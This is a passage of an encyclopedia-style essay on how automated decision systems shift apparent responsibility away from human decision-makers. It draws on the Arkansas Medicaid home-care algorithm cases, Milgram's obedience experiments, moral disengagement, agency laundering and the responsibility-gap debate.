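# Location of liability: how automated decision systems distance decision-makers from the people they affect

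## What "location of liability" means

The location of liability is the person or thing that seems responsible for a decision. The phrase stands for the claim that automated decision systems shift apparent responsibility from humans to the machine, and that the humans who run them then feel less answerable to the people affected. These systems are software that makes or recommends decisions about people, whether it runs on a fixed formula, a learned model or an AI agent. Welfare agencies, hospitals, courts, employers and armies all use them.

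"Location of liability" is not an established term and has no known originator. The nearest wording in the research literature is "location of responsibility", which Porter (2023) uses to mean working out who is responsible for what an AI system does, partly so that victims can get justice and compensation. A Tech Policy Press commentary on AI that discriminates against job applicants comes closer in meaning with its remark that software "relocates the authorship of the outcome". Two better-known terms describe related ideas. Moral outsourcing is data scientist Rumman Chowdhury's name for handing ethical decisions to algorithms or other outside parties. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) define agency laundering as obscuring one's own responsibility by bringing a technology or process into a decision. Agency laundering is wrong by definition, whereas the shift that location of liability describes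 could also happen to a conscientious official who never meant to avoid responsibility.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

A dispute in Arkansas illustrates most of the claim. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, moved to the state in 2008 and joined a home-care programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. A nurse allotted her 56 hours a week with a carer, the most the programme then allowed. In 2016 an assessor came for a routine reassessment, typed notes into a computer and told Dobbs that she would now get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs pleaded. By her account, neither she nor the assessor quite understood what had happened. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas who took up the recipients' cases, recalls nurses saying of the cuts, "It's not me; it's the computer."

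For about seventeen years before that, nurses at the Arkansas Department of Human Services had set the hours by professional judgement, as the Arkansas Supreme Court recounted in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). They already used an electronic questionnaire, but in 2016 the department began using the answers to set the hours by algorithm. A nurse still asked the recipient 286 questions, and about 60 of the items now fed the algorithm, which worked like a flowchart and fitted on some 20 printed pages. It sorted each person into one of 23 tiers. The department had fixed the weekly hours for each tier, from six to 81, and a nurse who thought the result was wrong could not move anyone to another tier. For some people, a score of three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

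The seven people who sued in state court said that the switch had cut their hours by 43% on average. Peggy Sanders, who has heart failure and kidney disease, went from 48 hours to 21. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19, and testified that she had sat in soiled clothing and gone without food because she could not prepare meals. These were among the worst cases. Across the whole programme, 47% of recipients lost hours and 43% gained them, according to department figures to May 2016 cited by the plaintiffs. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' legal team, says that about 4,000 of 8,000 recipients faced cuts but does not mention the increases. The increases are relevant because they fit the state's defence that the formula was "much more objective" than nurses, whose discretion, it said, had left room for favouritism. Recipients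 replied that the state had no evidence of favouritism.

The first lawsuit came to trial in a federal court in October 2016. The plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube, and the department had reduced her care from 46 hours to 35. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithm, went through her assessment during the trial and found that the software had placed her in too mild a category, as Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Nobody at the department had noticed. An outside vendor had implemented a version of the tool that took no account of diabetes, which The Markup (2020) describes as inadvertent. Fries later estimated that the omission had worked against about 19% of recipients, though he would not call it an error. A separate coding mistake over cerebral palsy produced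 wrong calculations for hundreds of people, mostly too low, which the vendor's president acknowledged was "an error on our part".

Jacobs won, but on narrower grounds than later retellings suggest. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled that the department had not properly notified her of the change and its reasons. It dismissed her claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules a recipient could find out. The state case was also decided on notice. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs because the department had probably broken the law on rule-making. Its public notice had left out the new method, and an official had assured recipients by letter, "You will continue to receive the same services." In May 2018, circuit judge Wendell Griffen barred the use of the algorithm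 for everyone until the department adopted it properly.

Legal Aid thought that nurses could go back to using their judgement. The state asked the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees the programme and normally pays about 70% of its cost. In an email that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018, the federal official George Failla answered that Arkansas had to use the assessment method named in its federal waiver, the document authorising the programme. He wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", so the state "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours. De Liban objected that Failla was replying to a "very short and slanted" letter from the state, that no federal regulation required an algorithm, and that nurses had used discretion under the same federal oversight until 2016. Meanwhile,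 the department said that it had no permitted way of assessing anyone, and 870 applications were waiting.

After the department held public hearings and passed a new rule, Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018 and the algorithm came back. In April 2019 the state's highest court overturned a finding that the department had been in contempt of Griffen's order, according to a later report in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The court also dismissed the department's remaining appeal as moot in a second *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), because by then the state had moved to another method. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* says a court threw the algorithm out, but that was true only of the 2015 rule, and only for a few months. None of these rulings forbade a state to set a disabled person's hours by formula, and the replacement is also a formula. According to the later lawsuit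 *Elder v. Putnam*, a nurse employed by a company called Optum asks the questions, an algorithm determines the tier, and the department allocates the services.

### Who cut the hours

Dobbs is the affected person, about whom the system produced a decision. The assessor is the operator, who works with the output case by case. The department is the deployer, along with the officials in it who chose the system and set its rules. Fries and InterRAI, the non-profit research group that licensed the tool, are the designers, and the vendor was the intermediary between them and the state.

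Each could give a partly true answer when asked who had cut Dobbs's hours. The assessor could correctly say that nurses did not set the tier. But the nurse did record the answers, and De Liban found an amputee marked down as having no foot problems, and people whose scores swung widely between assessments although their condition had not changed. (Fries says that studies suggest such swings are rare.) Fries could say that InterRAI had supplied only a way of sorting people by need. He had advised the state to phase in the changes and to give humans some room to adjust the results, and he called what Arkansas did instead "really stupid". The vendor could say that it was responsible only for the coding. Officials could say that the formula was objective and, from June 2018, could point to the federal government.

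Dobbs was in the weakest position to say who had decided, and an appeal was little help. A recipient who does not know how the software works can hardly show that it has made a mistake. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed their cuts and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who had argued over procedure.

The department had made more choices than any of the other parties. The algorithm fixed the proportions between levels of care, so that one tier might get twice the hours of another, but the department decided how many hours that came to. It also took away the nurses' discretion, set the starting date, and renewed the waiver that later restricted it. Some of Dobbs's loss may still have come from a mistake that no official intended. The department quietly restored her hours around the time the cerebral palsy error came to light, and De Liban suspects a connection.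 The explanation "It's the computer" fairly described how little the nurse could do, but not who had made the decisions.

Outsiders also have trouble assigning responsibility. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists InterRAI as the developer and the department as the deployer, but omits the vendor, the only party to have admitted a coding error. According to a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (Blog of the APA, 2023), automated systems cannot answer for their own decisions, and it is hard to make a clear case against either the institutions that deploy them or the programmers who build them.

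### The claim in four steps

The claim that automation moves the location of liability is a chain of four smaller ones.

1. People defer to the system's output, following it in place of their own judgement.
2. Responsibility for the decision then seems to be the machine's.
3. The humans involved feel less answerable for it.
4. They therefore act differently towards the affected people than they would have done if they had decided unaided.

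Any of these can be true without the next one being true. For example, a nurse might follow the computer every time and still worry about the results. An official might feel no responsibility and still treat people the same way as before.

The Arkansas case is better evidence for some of the steps than for others. Nurses there deferred to the machine completely, but the rules required them to, so the case cannot show whether they would have followed it if they had been free to choose. That would take evidence of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output even when correct evidence contradicts it. A similar dispute over home-care funding in Idaho comes closer to voluntary deference. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho says that the people hearing appeals there would look at the formula's result and say that questioning it was "beyond my authority and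 my expertise".

The evidence for the second step is what the nurses said, as their opponents' lawyer remembers it. The nurses may have meant that the computer was to blame, or only that they had no power to change the figure. The vocabulary used for newer systems may itself encourage the shift. An opinion piece on AIhub argues that calling AI agents autonomous confuses software that runs without supervision with a moral agent, and that this confusion helps to deflect responsibility.

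The limited evidence from Arkansas on the third step is mixed. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, they discussed it in internal emails that later reached a journalist. Some suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cut, which sounds as if they did not feel they owed anyone much. Then one of them wrote that compensating those people "feels like the right thing to do" and would put the department on the right side of the story. So even with the algorithm in place, at least one official still felt answerable or saw an advantage in appearing so.

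The fourth step is the hardest to establish, because it needs a comparison with what the same people would have done without the machine. Arkansas might have cut care anyway, since states under pressure to contain costs have done so by other means, and a nurse with full discretion can be harsh too. The decision to cut may also come before the formula, if officials choose a formula to spare themselves an argument over an unpopular cut they already want to make. Acting differently also need not mean acting worse. The state defended the change on the grounds that a nurse who cannot adjust the hours cannot be generous to a favourite.

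### Felt, attributed, moral and legal responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and much of the disagreement about automation comes from people switching between them. Felt responsibility is how far a person feels that an outcome is their own doing and that they must answer for it. The third step concerns only this feeling, which can be mistaken, since people can feel more or less responsible than they are. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in personnel selection, distinguishes responsibility for a task, which people can take on themselves, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, which often comes from the law or an employer. The Arkansas nurses still had the task of assessing people but could not explain the hours.

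Attributed responsibility is how far other people hold someone responsible. It does not depend only on who caused what. According to *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of how observers judge an AI-assisted legal decision, such judgements may also reflect a person's authority, duties and chances to prevent the error. Dobbs went "ballistic" at the assessor, who was the one person in the room but had the least say in the result.

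Neither a person's own feelings nor other people's can settle whether that person is morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. An Arkansas nurse after 2016 partly meets the first condition, by recording the answers, and barely meets the other two. The officials meet all three for the cuts in general, since they set the hours, had a choice, and by their own spokesperson's account "knew there would be changes for some individuals". Their responsibility for the coding errors is less clear. They did not know about the errors, so the question is whether an agency that makes people's daily care depend on software ought to have checked it first.

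Someone is legally liable for a harm if a court can make them pay compensation or punish them for it. The Arkansas rulings established little liability of this kind. The federal judgment gave Jacobs an injunction and her legal costs, and the state's highest court described the recipients' injuries as ones "for which money damages are not available". Yet the judges had no difficulty finding a party to address, since the department or its director was the defendant throughout.

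The word "liability" can therefore mislead. A different version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces much of the discussion of computing to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated role-responsibility (the duties of a post), causal responsibility and liability-responsibility, among other senses. Liability in Hart's sense covers moral blame as well as legal penalty. The phrase needs this wider meaning because a department can be fully liable in law while everyone who works there feels that the computer was responsible.

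### Distance from the person and distance from the decision

Automation can separate people from those their decisions affect, or from the decisions themselves. Either separation becomes moral distance when it weakens concern for the people affected. The clearest example of the first in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry is a pilot who flies a drone from a control station half a world away. Such a person may not know the people an action will affect and may see little of what happens to them, and the entry suggests that this can reduce the sense of responsibility. The pilot is still close to the decision because they control the drone directly.

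The Arkansas assessor was in the reverse situation, face to face with Dobbs but unable to change the number on the screen. The officials who set the hours for each tier were close to the decision but did not need to meet her. Before 2016, one nurse both saw the recipient and set the hours. Designers are usually remote in both ways, since they write the rules in advance, sometimes by years, and rarely see the results. Fries was an exception for part of one trial, when a lawyer asked him to place a particular 90-year-old woman in his own scheme.

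## Why a machine in between might weaken responsibility

The arguments for the claim come from social psychology and from writing about computers. Psychologists have studied how people come to harm others when someone else is in charge or when many people each do a small part, but their best-known experiments did not involve computers. From the 1970s on, writers on computing argued that machines could have a similar effect, though they relied more on examples than experiments.

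### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he told them was a study of memory. As Milgram (1974) explained in *Obedience to Authority*, each volunteer acted as a "teacher", who tested a "learner" on word pairs and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake. The shocks were labelled in thirty steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version he sat in the next room, and the teacher could hear him demand to be let out at 150 volts and scream at 285. An experimenter stayed with the teacher and told him to continue whenever he hesitated.

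Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most of them with 40 people. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compiled the results, which include these:

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, audible cries | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
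| Teacher reads the questions, another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves a telephone number | 9 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants acting as teachers were told to give a learner what they believed were electric shocks. Hearing the learner through a wall made almost no difference to whether teachers obeyed. Obedience dropped when he was in the same room, and dropped a little further when the teacher had to touch him. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* quotes a March 1962 note in which Milgram wrote that a learner who comes closer "becomes a real person, acquires a face". He later tested teachers whose learner was a friend or relative, and only 3 of 20 continued to the highest shock.

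The version of Milgram's experiment in which someone else gave the shocks most closely resembles the situation of an official who enters data into a computer. The subject kept the procedure going but did not press the switch, and nearly every subject carried on. According to Milgram, they said afterwards that the responsibility lay with the man at the switch. He thought that in modern life a person is often "only an intermediate link in a chain of evil action". His example was Adolf Eichmann, who was sickened when he toured the concentration camps but could take part in mass murder by shuffling papers at a desk.

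This result comes from a single group of 40, however. The man at the switch was also an actor who never refused, so each subject had an obedient colleague beside him. In another version, two such colleagues urged the subject to keep giving the shocks himself, and 29 of 40 did. The presence of obedient colleagues may therefore explain part of the rise from 25 to 37, but probably not all of it.

Milgram also described what he called "counteranthropomorphism", the habit of treating something that people made and run as if it were beyond human control. When teachers hesitated, the experimenter told them, "The experiment requires that you continue." One subject kept repeating, "It's got to go on." Milgram remarked that subjects did not think to ask whose experiment it was. This fits the second step of the claim, that responsibility comes to seem the machine's, and it does not require anyone to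 believe that the machine has a mind. An official can treat a formula as beyond anyone's control and forget that a colleague chose it.

### Did the subjects feel less responsible?

Milgram thought that people who obey come to see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes, a condition he called the agentic state. When asked why they had continued, subjects typically said that they were doing what they were told and would not have done it by themselves. He believed that they really had stopped feeling responsible and worried instead about doing the job well, so he did not regard their answer as an excuse invented afterwards. If he was right, the experiments would support most of the claim, though with a human authority in place of the machine: people defer, feel less answerable and then do things they would not have done alone.

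The obedience itself is fairly well established, although some subjects may have seen through the deception. Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared subjects who fully believed that the shocks hurt with those who had doubts. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* reports that the believers gave lower shocks on average in 18 of the 23 versions. The psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They reply that the subjects overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and that obedient and disobedient subjects reported similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications from around the world. Both sides could be right if most subjects believed and the doubters gave somewhat stronger shocks. Doubt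 might also explain some of the effect of nearness, since a man writhing in the same room may be more convincing than a voice through a wall.

Tomasz Grzyb, a Polish psychologist who has repeated the experiments, raises a different problem. Milgram ran the versions at different times and then compared them, so something other than distance may have changed too. Grzyb's team therefore planned a single experiment that varied where people were positioned. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the experiment found that a nearby authority promotes obedience.

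Milgram's view of what went on in his subjects' minds has less support. He described them as absorbed in technique, reading out the word pairs "with exquisite articulation". *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 recorded sessions that suggests otherwise. For each shock, subjects had to follow five steps in order, such as reading the question and announcing the voltage. None of those who went to 450 volts kept to the sequence throughout. On average they broke it 48.4% of the time, against 30.6% for those who eventually refused. Most often, they broke it by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. They may have been panicking or trying not to hear him, but they were not taking comfort in doing the task well.

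Milgram also asked subjects to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), which defends the agentic state, concedes that the answers do not fit the idea neatly. Those who disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible, but those who obeyed held the experimenter only slightly more responsible than themselves. They answered after the session, when they may already have felt guilty, so they may have felt differently while giving the shocks. Still, these answers are the closest Milgram came to measuring felt responsibility, and they show that it shifted modestly but did not disappear.

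The same paper reports an experiment that tried to raise people's sense of responsibility. Forty participants taught the learner the material before testing him, so his mistakes were partly their doing, and another 40 only tested him. The shocks stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Nine of those who had taught refused to finish, compared with four of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experimenter had to prompt the teaching group more often, and that difference was statistically significant. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text, describes related work from 2011 by Burger, Girgis and Manning, who found that a sense of personal responsibility was important in the decision to resist. Concern for the victim could make people reluctant to continue without making them stop.

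### Moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, gave a more general explanation that does not depend on direct orders. People usually avoid harming others partly because they would condemn themselves for it. Bandura called avoiding this self-condemnation moral disengagement, and he listed eight ways people do it, including euphemism, playing down the harm and blaming the victim. Two of the eight involve responsibility. In displacement, people see their actions as the decision of some authority. In diffusion, they share the work or the decision with so many others that each person's part feels small.

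Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested diffusion of responsibility in 1975 by letting subjects choose the strength of the shocks. People chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others than when they were personally responsible. Describing the victims in degrading terms had an even larger effect. Nobody ordered the subjects to hurt anyone, so obedience cannot explain the result.

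Moral disengagement connects the third step of the claim to the fourth. If the prospect of self-condemnation holds people back, then someone who feels less answerable will treat others worse. Both mechanisms have obvious counterparts in automation. An operator can displace responsibility onto the system, and the designer, vendor, deployer and operator can each feel that they did only a small part. Bandura's account does not establish that people will accept software as an authority, or as a colleague who shares the blame.

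Disengagement can also begin after the harm. Many of Milgram's subjects disparaged the learner after shocking him, with remarks such as "He was so stupid and stubborn he deserved to get shocked." A caseworker who has just passed on a cut might similarly come to think the recipient had never needed the help. That belief would change how the caseworker treated the recipient afterwards, even if the caseworker had felt fully responsible at the time.

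### Early warnings about computers

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was one of the first computer scientists to argue that computers could remove responsibility altogether. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he pointed out that many programmers patch large systems over many years, until nobody understands the whole. Such a system has no author in any useful sense, so nobody can explain why it gives the answers it does, and it has no underlying theory that anyone could dispute. His most disturbing example came from the Vietnam War. He wrote that officers who had no idea how their programs worked used computers to pick out areas where pilots could fire at will. He thought policymakers in this position had handed over their decisions while still imagining that they were making them.

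This argument supports the first two steps, but its last part is hard to reconcile with the third. An official who wrongly believes he is in charge presumably still feels responsible, even though the machine has taken over the decision.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out why it becomes hard to find anyone to answer for the harm a computer does. On the account of blame that Nissenbaum adopted, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty, and they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a group that included Nissenbaum, restated the four barriers that get in the way:

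- Many hands. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose work caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents all played a part.
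- "Bugs". Developers present errors as an unavoidable part of software, so that no one seems to be at fault.
- The computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent, which draws attention away from the humans.
- Ownership without liability. Software companies insist on their property rights while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what their products do.

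According to Nissenbaum, people are tempted to blame the computer because it often does a job that a person in a responsible position used to do, and because it is one of the causes of the harm. Once people have found one explanation, they look less hard for others. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.

Cooper and colleagues describe a newer version of the same excuse. If developers promise that a program will detect tumours with 94% accuracy, and it does, they can attribute every missed tumour to the expected 6% error, as if the error rate were a natural property of the program and not something people had decided to accept. Manufacturers sometimes blame the user instead, to draw attention away from a confusing product. Responsibility then seems to move from the company to a person, the opposite of what the claim implies.

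Nissenbaum's barriers mostly concern whether people are held responsible, rather than whether they feel responsible. Some people shielded by the barriers may not know they are at fault, while others may know and keep quiet. The barriers therefore support the second step but offer little evidence about the third.

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, made a more psychological argument about the people who operate weapons. Cummings used the term "moral buffer" for a computer interface that puts emotional distance between users and the results of their actions. Acting through a screen creates some of this distance. Software that recommends a course of action adds to it, because users may begin to treat the recommendation as the computer's decision. This argument bears directly on the second and third steps. Designers also have some influence over the outcome, since they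 can make the consequences of a click more or less visible.

Rumman Chowdhury's phrase "moral outsourcing" applies to the people who build and sell technology as well as those who use it. Chowdhury gives the example of a developer who makes a harmful product and says they were only doing their job. Another example is the public's anger at machines for "taking jobs", when employers chose to replace their workers. Here, as with Nissenbaum's scapegoat, observers put responsibility in the wrong place, and an employer may be glad of the confusion without having said anything to encourage it.

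### When delegation becomes agency laundering

The people who deploy a system can also encourage the confusion. Rubel and colleagues begin their account of agency laundering with an invented case without a computer. A university department chair wants to abolish a subject but is afraid of the people who teach it. The chair hands the decision to a committee after making sure that its members also want to abolish the subject. When the teachers complain, the chair says the committee made the decision.

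The authors derive five conditions from this, all of which must hold. Their examples include the school district in Houston, Texas, which used a statistical system called EVAAS to rate teachers by their students' test results and considered the ratings when it dismissed people.

| Condition for agency laundering | The Houston school district |
|---|---|
| The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity. | The district is responsible for hiring, promoting and dismissing teachers. |
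| The agent ensures that some other process, person or body has a causal role in that area. | It uses EVAAS ratings in those decisions. |
| The agent credits the other party's actions, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability. | It defends EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress. |
| By doing these two things, the agent obscures the extent of its own causal role. | Talk of reliability hides the district's choice to dismiss teachers over results that they may not have caused. |
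| As a result, the agent fails to account properly for events for which it is morally responsible. | It tells teachers they are losing their jobs for being ineffective, which the ratings do not establish. |

The objection to the ratings is that a student's progress is not the same as the teacher's contribution to it. Rubel and colleagues cite a 2014 American Statistical Association statement that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the test scores such systems use. Teachers also could not check their ratings. Each score depended on all the others, so recalculating one meant recalculating them all, at great expense.

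Without the last condition, almost any delegation would count as laundering. Suppose the chair sets up the committee out of a sincere belief in democratic decisions, while knowing how it will vote. This chair owes the teachers an explanation only for setting up the committee, and can give one openly. Similarly, an agency is not laundering if it adopts a risk score to make its decisions less arbitrary, admits the score's faults and defends its choice to use it.

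The Houston case is less clear-cut than the table makes it look. The district did not hide that it used the ratings, and a defender could say that it simply chose a bad measure. Rubel and colleagues answer that the teachers got a misleading reason for their dismissal, which kept them from demanding the real one. That seems right if the district knew how little the ratings could show about an individual teacher. If it did not know, the case looks more like incompetence, although Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder their agency without meaning to.

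Managers who launder their agency may know very well that they are responsible. Their conduct bears on the second of the four steps, because they make the decision look like the system's. It might even count against the third, since someone who hides a decision probably expects to have to answer for it.

### Is a computer like Milgram's experimenter?

Milgram's authority was a man in the same room who told people what to do. A computer is not physically present in that way, and many systems only make recommendations. The version of Milgram's experiment with recorded instructions is perhaps the closest match to using a computer. In that version, 15 of 40 people went to the end, compared with 25 when the experimenter was present. Even these subjects had met the experimenter, though, because he explained the study in person before leaving.

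Some researchers think that Milgram's subjects obeyed mainly because they dreaded a confrontation. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* cites an analysis by Künstler (2024) that divides the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping meant an open clash with the experimenter. An average of 54.61% of subjects went to the end in the versions where it did, compared with 11.25% in the others. On this view, software should have much less power than the experimenter had, because a caseworker can reject a score without confronting anyone. The caseworker may still have to explain the rejection to a supervisor, but the supervisor is then the authority rather than the software.

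People also follow computers because they expect them to be right, which had little to do with Milgram's experiment. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 passengers, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking military aircraft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because they assumed, without being ordered to, that its sophisticated Aegis defence system was giving its crew better information.

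The difference affects how much of the claim Milgram can support. Someone who obeys against their own judgement has a reason to say the act was not theirs. Someone who trusts a computer has been persuaded and can still feel responsible, much as a doctor who relies on a blood test still feels responsible for the treatment. Deferring out of trust is enough for the first step of the claim but does not necessarily lead to the second or third.

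Drone warfare complicates the other half of the analogy, the effect of distance. In Milgram's experiments, a closer learner was also easier to see. A drone crew may be thousands of miles from its target yet watch the person for days and then see the results of the strike on camera. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators in the US Air Force and found that 4.3% reported symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They gave a higher figure, 10–18%, for troops returning from deployment, so working from a distance may offer some protection, but not complete protection. The survey also measured distress, which is not quite the same as feeling responsible.

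Physical distance probably matters less than what the operator can see. Remote-controlled machines can even show soldiers and rescue workers what lies around the next corner, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, and so help them consider the consequences of their actions. By this measure, a benefits official who sees only a list of scores is further from the people on the list than a drone pilot is from a target, even if the official lives in the same town as those people.

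### What the machine adds to bureaucracy

Clerks could point to the rules long before they could point to a computer. Milgram put much of the blame on the division of labour, in which each person sees only a small part of what is going on. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a writer and investment bank analyst, similarly describes "accountability sinks", organisational arrangements that leave no one responsible for a decision. A rule book or a set of best practices can be an accountability sink as easily as a computer system can. One of his examples is a cargo of 440 ground squirrels that reached Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999 without the right import papers. The staff could neither forward the animals nor send them back, so they followed the procedure and put them through an industrial shredder.

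Davies is especially concerned that complaints do not reach anyone who could act on them, because the staff who deal with customers cannot change the policy and the managers who set it never meet customers. This is a simpler argument for the third step of the claim than Milgram's or Bandura's, because managers need not talk themselves out of feeling responsible for a harm they never hear about. But it applies to large organisations in general, and software is only one way of producing the effect.

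*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that bureaucracy's formal rules and procedures arose partly to protect people from officials who decided however they liked. Because bureaucracies can be arbitrary too, they often add safeguards such as a duty to give reasons and a chance to correct mistakes. Automation can remove these safeguards while keeping the rules. For example, a clerk can write a note in the margin of a paper form, but a program cannot use a fact that does not fit one of its fields. Programmers who have to turn a vague policy into code may also end up deciding what the policy means without having the authority to do so. And when a program has replaced the caseworker, "the decision seems to be made by no one", in the chapter's words, and the applicant may have no one to argue with.

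In one respect, software ought to make responsibility easier to trace, because it applies the same rule to everyone and someone must have approved that rule. When a hundred officials each use their own judgement, unfairness can go unnoticed in thousands of decisions that no one compares. The Arkansas formula was harsh to some people, but it was possible to find out who had set the hours for each tier. It would have been much harder to trace responsibility for the habits of individual nurses.

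This advantage depends on the type of system. The textbook chapter distinguishes software that applies rules written by officials, software that learns to imitate past human judgements, and software that finds its own rules from patterns in data. With written rules, an affected person can at least ask who wrote them and why. When a system has found its own rules, the best answer may be that people with certain characteristics defaulted or reoffended more often. Officials still choose what the system should predict and which data it learns from, and they decide to act on the result. But they may never have considered the criterion that led to someone being refused a loan. That is hard to imagine with written rules, because somebody had to write them.

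Artificial intelligence also differs from a rule book in how people talk about it. Cooper and colleagues observe that developers and commentators call AI systems intelligent, which makes the systems sound as if they could deserve blame. A regulation can seem beyond human control, as "the experiment" did to Milgram's subjects, but nobody thinks the regulation itself decided anything. An official with an AI system can claim either that the outcome was out of human hands or that the system decided it.

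## Whether responsibility is really lost or only hidden

Few philosophers accept that a machine can be responsible for a decision. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot, because an AI system cannot choose to act differently and so can have tasks but no duties. The claim that no human is responsible either is harder to dismiss. Philosophers have argued since 2004 over whether machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible, a situation they call a responsibility gap. If such gaps exist, people who feel less answerable for what a machine does may sometimes be right.

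### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began with ordinary machines. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by providing instructions that describe what the machine will do. If someone using a candle normally burns down his house, he is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is at fault. If a technician on Earth lost a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody would blame the technician, and society would bear the loss.

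Matthias then imagined a vehicle that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to judge new ground. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that no human command sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained after landing. The general argument runs as follows:

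1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act otherwise.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias added that society cannot realistically give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. Society must therefore find a new way to deal with the harm the machines cause, or it will blame people unjustly.

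The argument's weak point is its move from "not fully" in the second step to "not enough" in the first. People are often responsible for things they could not fully predict, such as what a dog does off its lead. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without warning buyers of its dangers. He also stressed that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, so anyone who knows this before switching it on knows something important about what it will do.

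### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Many critics reply that somebody chose to use the machine. In *AI as Mediator*, Bob Williamson (2021) gives the example of a person who decides to take an umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above 30%. One day the forecast is lower, so the person leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked. Blaming the phone that showed the forecast would be absurd, because the person chose the rule and accepted the risk. But that person set a rule only for themselves. In Arkansas, Tammy Dobbs lost care under a rule that officials had set, which if anything makes the officials more responsible.

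The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a decision to a machine does not reduce the delegator's responsibility. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, illustrates this with hospital managers who must divide money between treatments. They would be responsible if they made the choice themselves, so on this view they should not escape responsibility by handing it to a machine. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the result is not. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field may be right to ask an arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decides. But the hospital managers have more to explain than the farmers, because an arbitrator can be asked to justify the division and a machine cannot.

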